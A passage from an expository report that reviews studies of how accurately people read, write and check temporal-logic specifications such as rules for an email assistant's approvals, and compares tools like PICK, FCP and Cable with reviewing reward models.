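People also misunderstand the operators in temporal formulas. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) surveyed students on a logic course and researchers who already knew LTL. Students made mistakes in 23% of their translations from LTL to English and 47% of those from English to LTL. For researchers, the error rates were 15% and 28%.

Several common mistakes would matter for the assistant's rule:

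- **Confusing U with W.** About half of the students misread "p until q" as allowing q never to happen. A designer who mixed up the two operators might write G(e → (¬s U a)), which rejects a draft that someone edits and then abandons.
- **Leaving out G.** This was the most common mistake in writing formulas. Without G, the main part of the assistant's rule becomes e → (¬s W a), which applies only to the first event. It accepts "e a e s", the trace in which the assistant changes an approved draft and sends it.
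- **Applying a condition at the wrong step.** For instance, some people thought that the second half of an "if … then" referred to the next step instead of the current one.

A later study, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, covered LTL on finite traces, the version used here for the assistant. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues tested students and researchers connected with a symposium on the subject. The table shows the share of wrong answers for three of the groups. The students new to LTL answered questions about infinite traces.

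| Task | Symposium researchers | Students on a course using finite-trace LTL, 2024 | Students new to LTL, after one lecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a trace satisfies a formula | 8% | 3% | 20% |
| Describe a formula in English | 20% | 16% | 39% |
| Write a formula from an English sentence | 34% | 25% | 63% |

The groups answered different questions, so the columns are not directly comparable, but within each group, judging a trace was the easiest task and writing a formula was the hardest. With mining, people don't have to write the formula, but a reviewer still has to work out what it means.

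### Judging everything a formula allows

Even someone who reads a formula correctly may miss some of what it permits. For example, G(e → F a) permits the trace "e s a", in which the approval comes late.

Siu and colleagues tested this kind of judgement on 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Participants saw a map for a game of capture the flag and an STL specification that restricted how the blue team could move. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win. They could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that some plan satisfied it but lost.

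On average, participants answered 45% of the questions correctly. Random guessing would have scored 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants were biased towards that answer, and they were wrong more often than right when a specification allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

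People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were equally confident when right and when wrong. The other participants were only slightly more confident in their correct answers. Siu and colleagues also presented the specifications as formulas, indented English text and decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but the format had no detectable effect on accuracy.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tried to improve on this result by making people work through examples. They divided most of their 55 participants into three groups:

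- The control group judged each specification without having to draw anything.
- A second group had to support every answer with examples. To call a specification valid, they drew three winning paths that satisfied it. To call it invalid, they drew one losing path that satisfied it.
- A third group did the same, but a program rejected any path that broke the specification.

The groups scored 62%, 66% and 67%, differences small enough to be due to chance. With only two possible answers, guessing would have given 50%. Drawing examples roughly doubled the time people took. Without feedback, 34% of their paths did not satisfy the specification.

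Correct examples did not always help either. When a specification allowed the team to lose, people who wrongly called it valid were more likely to have drawn paths that satisfied it. Three winning paths do not show that every path the specification allows will win. One participant used a better strategy, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and checking whether the specification would stop it.

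Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid specifications, so the bias towards "valid" may depend on the task. Their groups were small, and they excluded eight people who gave up, so they could have missed a moderate benefit from drawing examples. Both experiments used an unfamiliar game, and many participants had no formal training. An office manager would know much more about email approvals than these participants knew about the game, but no experiment has tested how much that helps.

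### Reviewing a reward model instead

Someone reviewing a neural reward model can judge only sampled outputs and their scores. Judging a single email is probably easier than judging a formula, but a few hundred samples can easily miss a rare fault.

People who provide preferences also make mistakes or disagree about what is better. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues report that the annotators who produced their training data agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and a separate group agreed on about 77%.

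Suppose one response in each pair is better and each annotator independently picks it with probability p. Two annotators then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 73% agreement implies each is right about 84% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because some disagreements are about taste and annotators can agree on the wrong answer.

That 84% can't fairly be compared with the 49% for incorrect assertions, because the tasks are so different. The mistakes also have different effects. A reward model learns from thousands of comparisons, so independent mistakes partly cancel out, but if a single reviewer approves a wrong rule, it stays in force until someone notices. Mistakes that everyone makes are a problem for both methods.

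### Choosing between example traces

Since people judge traces better than formulas, a tool can show them traces on which the candidate rules disagree. Prasad, Austen and colleagues built such a tool, PICK (*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*). The user describes a rule in ordinary language, and a language model proposes several formal versions, typically about four. PICK then shows the user two examples at a time, chosen to distinguish between the versions, and the user accepts or rejects each example.

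When the user accepts or rejects an example, PICK counts it against every version that classifies it differently, and it eliminates a version when two examples count against it. To be selected, a version must also accept at least one example that the user accepted.

The table shows how this could work for the assistant with four candidate rules.

| Trace | Office's answer | F a | G(e → F a) | (F a) U s | Intended rule |
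|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "e s a" | reject | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| "e a e s" | reject | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| "e a" | accept | accepts | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| "e s e a" | reject | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Examples against the rule | | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Four simple judgements leave only the intended rule, and nobody has to read a formula. The limit of two also protects against a single mistake. If someone accepted "e s a" by accident, one example would count against the intended rule, but the rule would not be eliminated. In early trials, Prasad and colleagues eliminated a version after a single conflicting example, and many participants had no versions left. This happened noticeably less often with a limit of two.

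In their experiments, PICK made people significantly more accurate on regular expressions (patterns for matching text) and access-control policies. For LTL, it let novices do as well as participants with relevant training. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most review aids. PICK may have helped where drawing paths did not, and one likely reason is that it finds the revealing examples for people, while Hurley and colleagues' participants had to think of their own.

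The same approach should suit mined rules, because a miner can often supply several formulas that fit the data. Roy and Huang find revealing traces by building an automaton that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy only one of two formulas. However, these traces won't reveal a mistake that all the candidates share, such as allowing the assistant to send an approved draft twice. PICK may also eliminate every candidate, which at least warns the user that none of them fits or that some of the answers conflict.

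### Automatic checkers

Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, distinguishes *conformance*, whether a piece of work satisfies a formal rule, from *fidelity*, whether the rule means what the person asked for. Programs can often decide conformance, but no procedure can decide fidelity in general. A concrete example can still show that a rule lacks fidelity, as "e s a" does for G(e → F a).

Shashank's system, FCP, checks AI-generated work against the original request and gives the requester specific questions about whatever it cannot settle. On four hardware designs, relying on assertions written by AI would have certified 23% of the violated requirements as satisfied, while FCP certified none. In another test, however, FCP certified three violations. All three came from one task, where two formal readings of the request and three language models had resolved an ambiguity in the same way, so using several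 models did not help.

A successful proof can also make a wrong specification look right. For *AuXSpec* (2026), one of the researchers reviewed 300 formal specifications by comparing each part with a plain-language description. The specifications contained 14 errors, and 9 were found only in this review. In those 9 cases, the researchers had already proved that an executable test agreed with the specification, but both were wrong in the same way.

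This also shows that an expert using a careful method can catch errors. The reviewer worked through a fixed list of questions and recorded an error only after producing a test case that exposed it. We cannot tell from the count how many errors the reviewer missed.

### Translation and grouping

The evidence that translating rules into ordinary language helps people judge them is weak. English text did not improve accuracy in Siu and colleagues' experiment. Kaufman and Murali added explanatory comments to some assertions and found no overall benefit, even when the comments were exact. Comments that left out a condition were worse than exact ones. People who saw these incomplete comments were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% for people who saw no comment, though that difference may be due to chance. They were also more confident. "Every edit needs approval" sounds like a reasonable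 summary of G(e → F a), but it is similarly incomplete because it leaves out that the approval may come after the email has gone out.

Grouping similar traces can reduce the work of checking a mined rule. *Debugging Temporal Specifications with Concept Analysis* (Ammons, Mandelin and colleagues, 2003) describes Cable, a tool that helps a person decide whether the traces behind a mined rule, or the traces that violate it, are correct. Cable groups traces that share features, so the person can label a whole group at once. On average, this took less than a third as many decisions as labelling traces individually, and in one case it took 28 decisions instead of 224.

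In the assistant's case, Cable might put hundreds of late approvals in one group, and the office could reject them all in one step. But these figures only count the decisions people make and don't show how many are wrong. When traces are grouped, one careless decision can mislabel hundreds of them.
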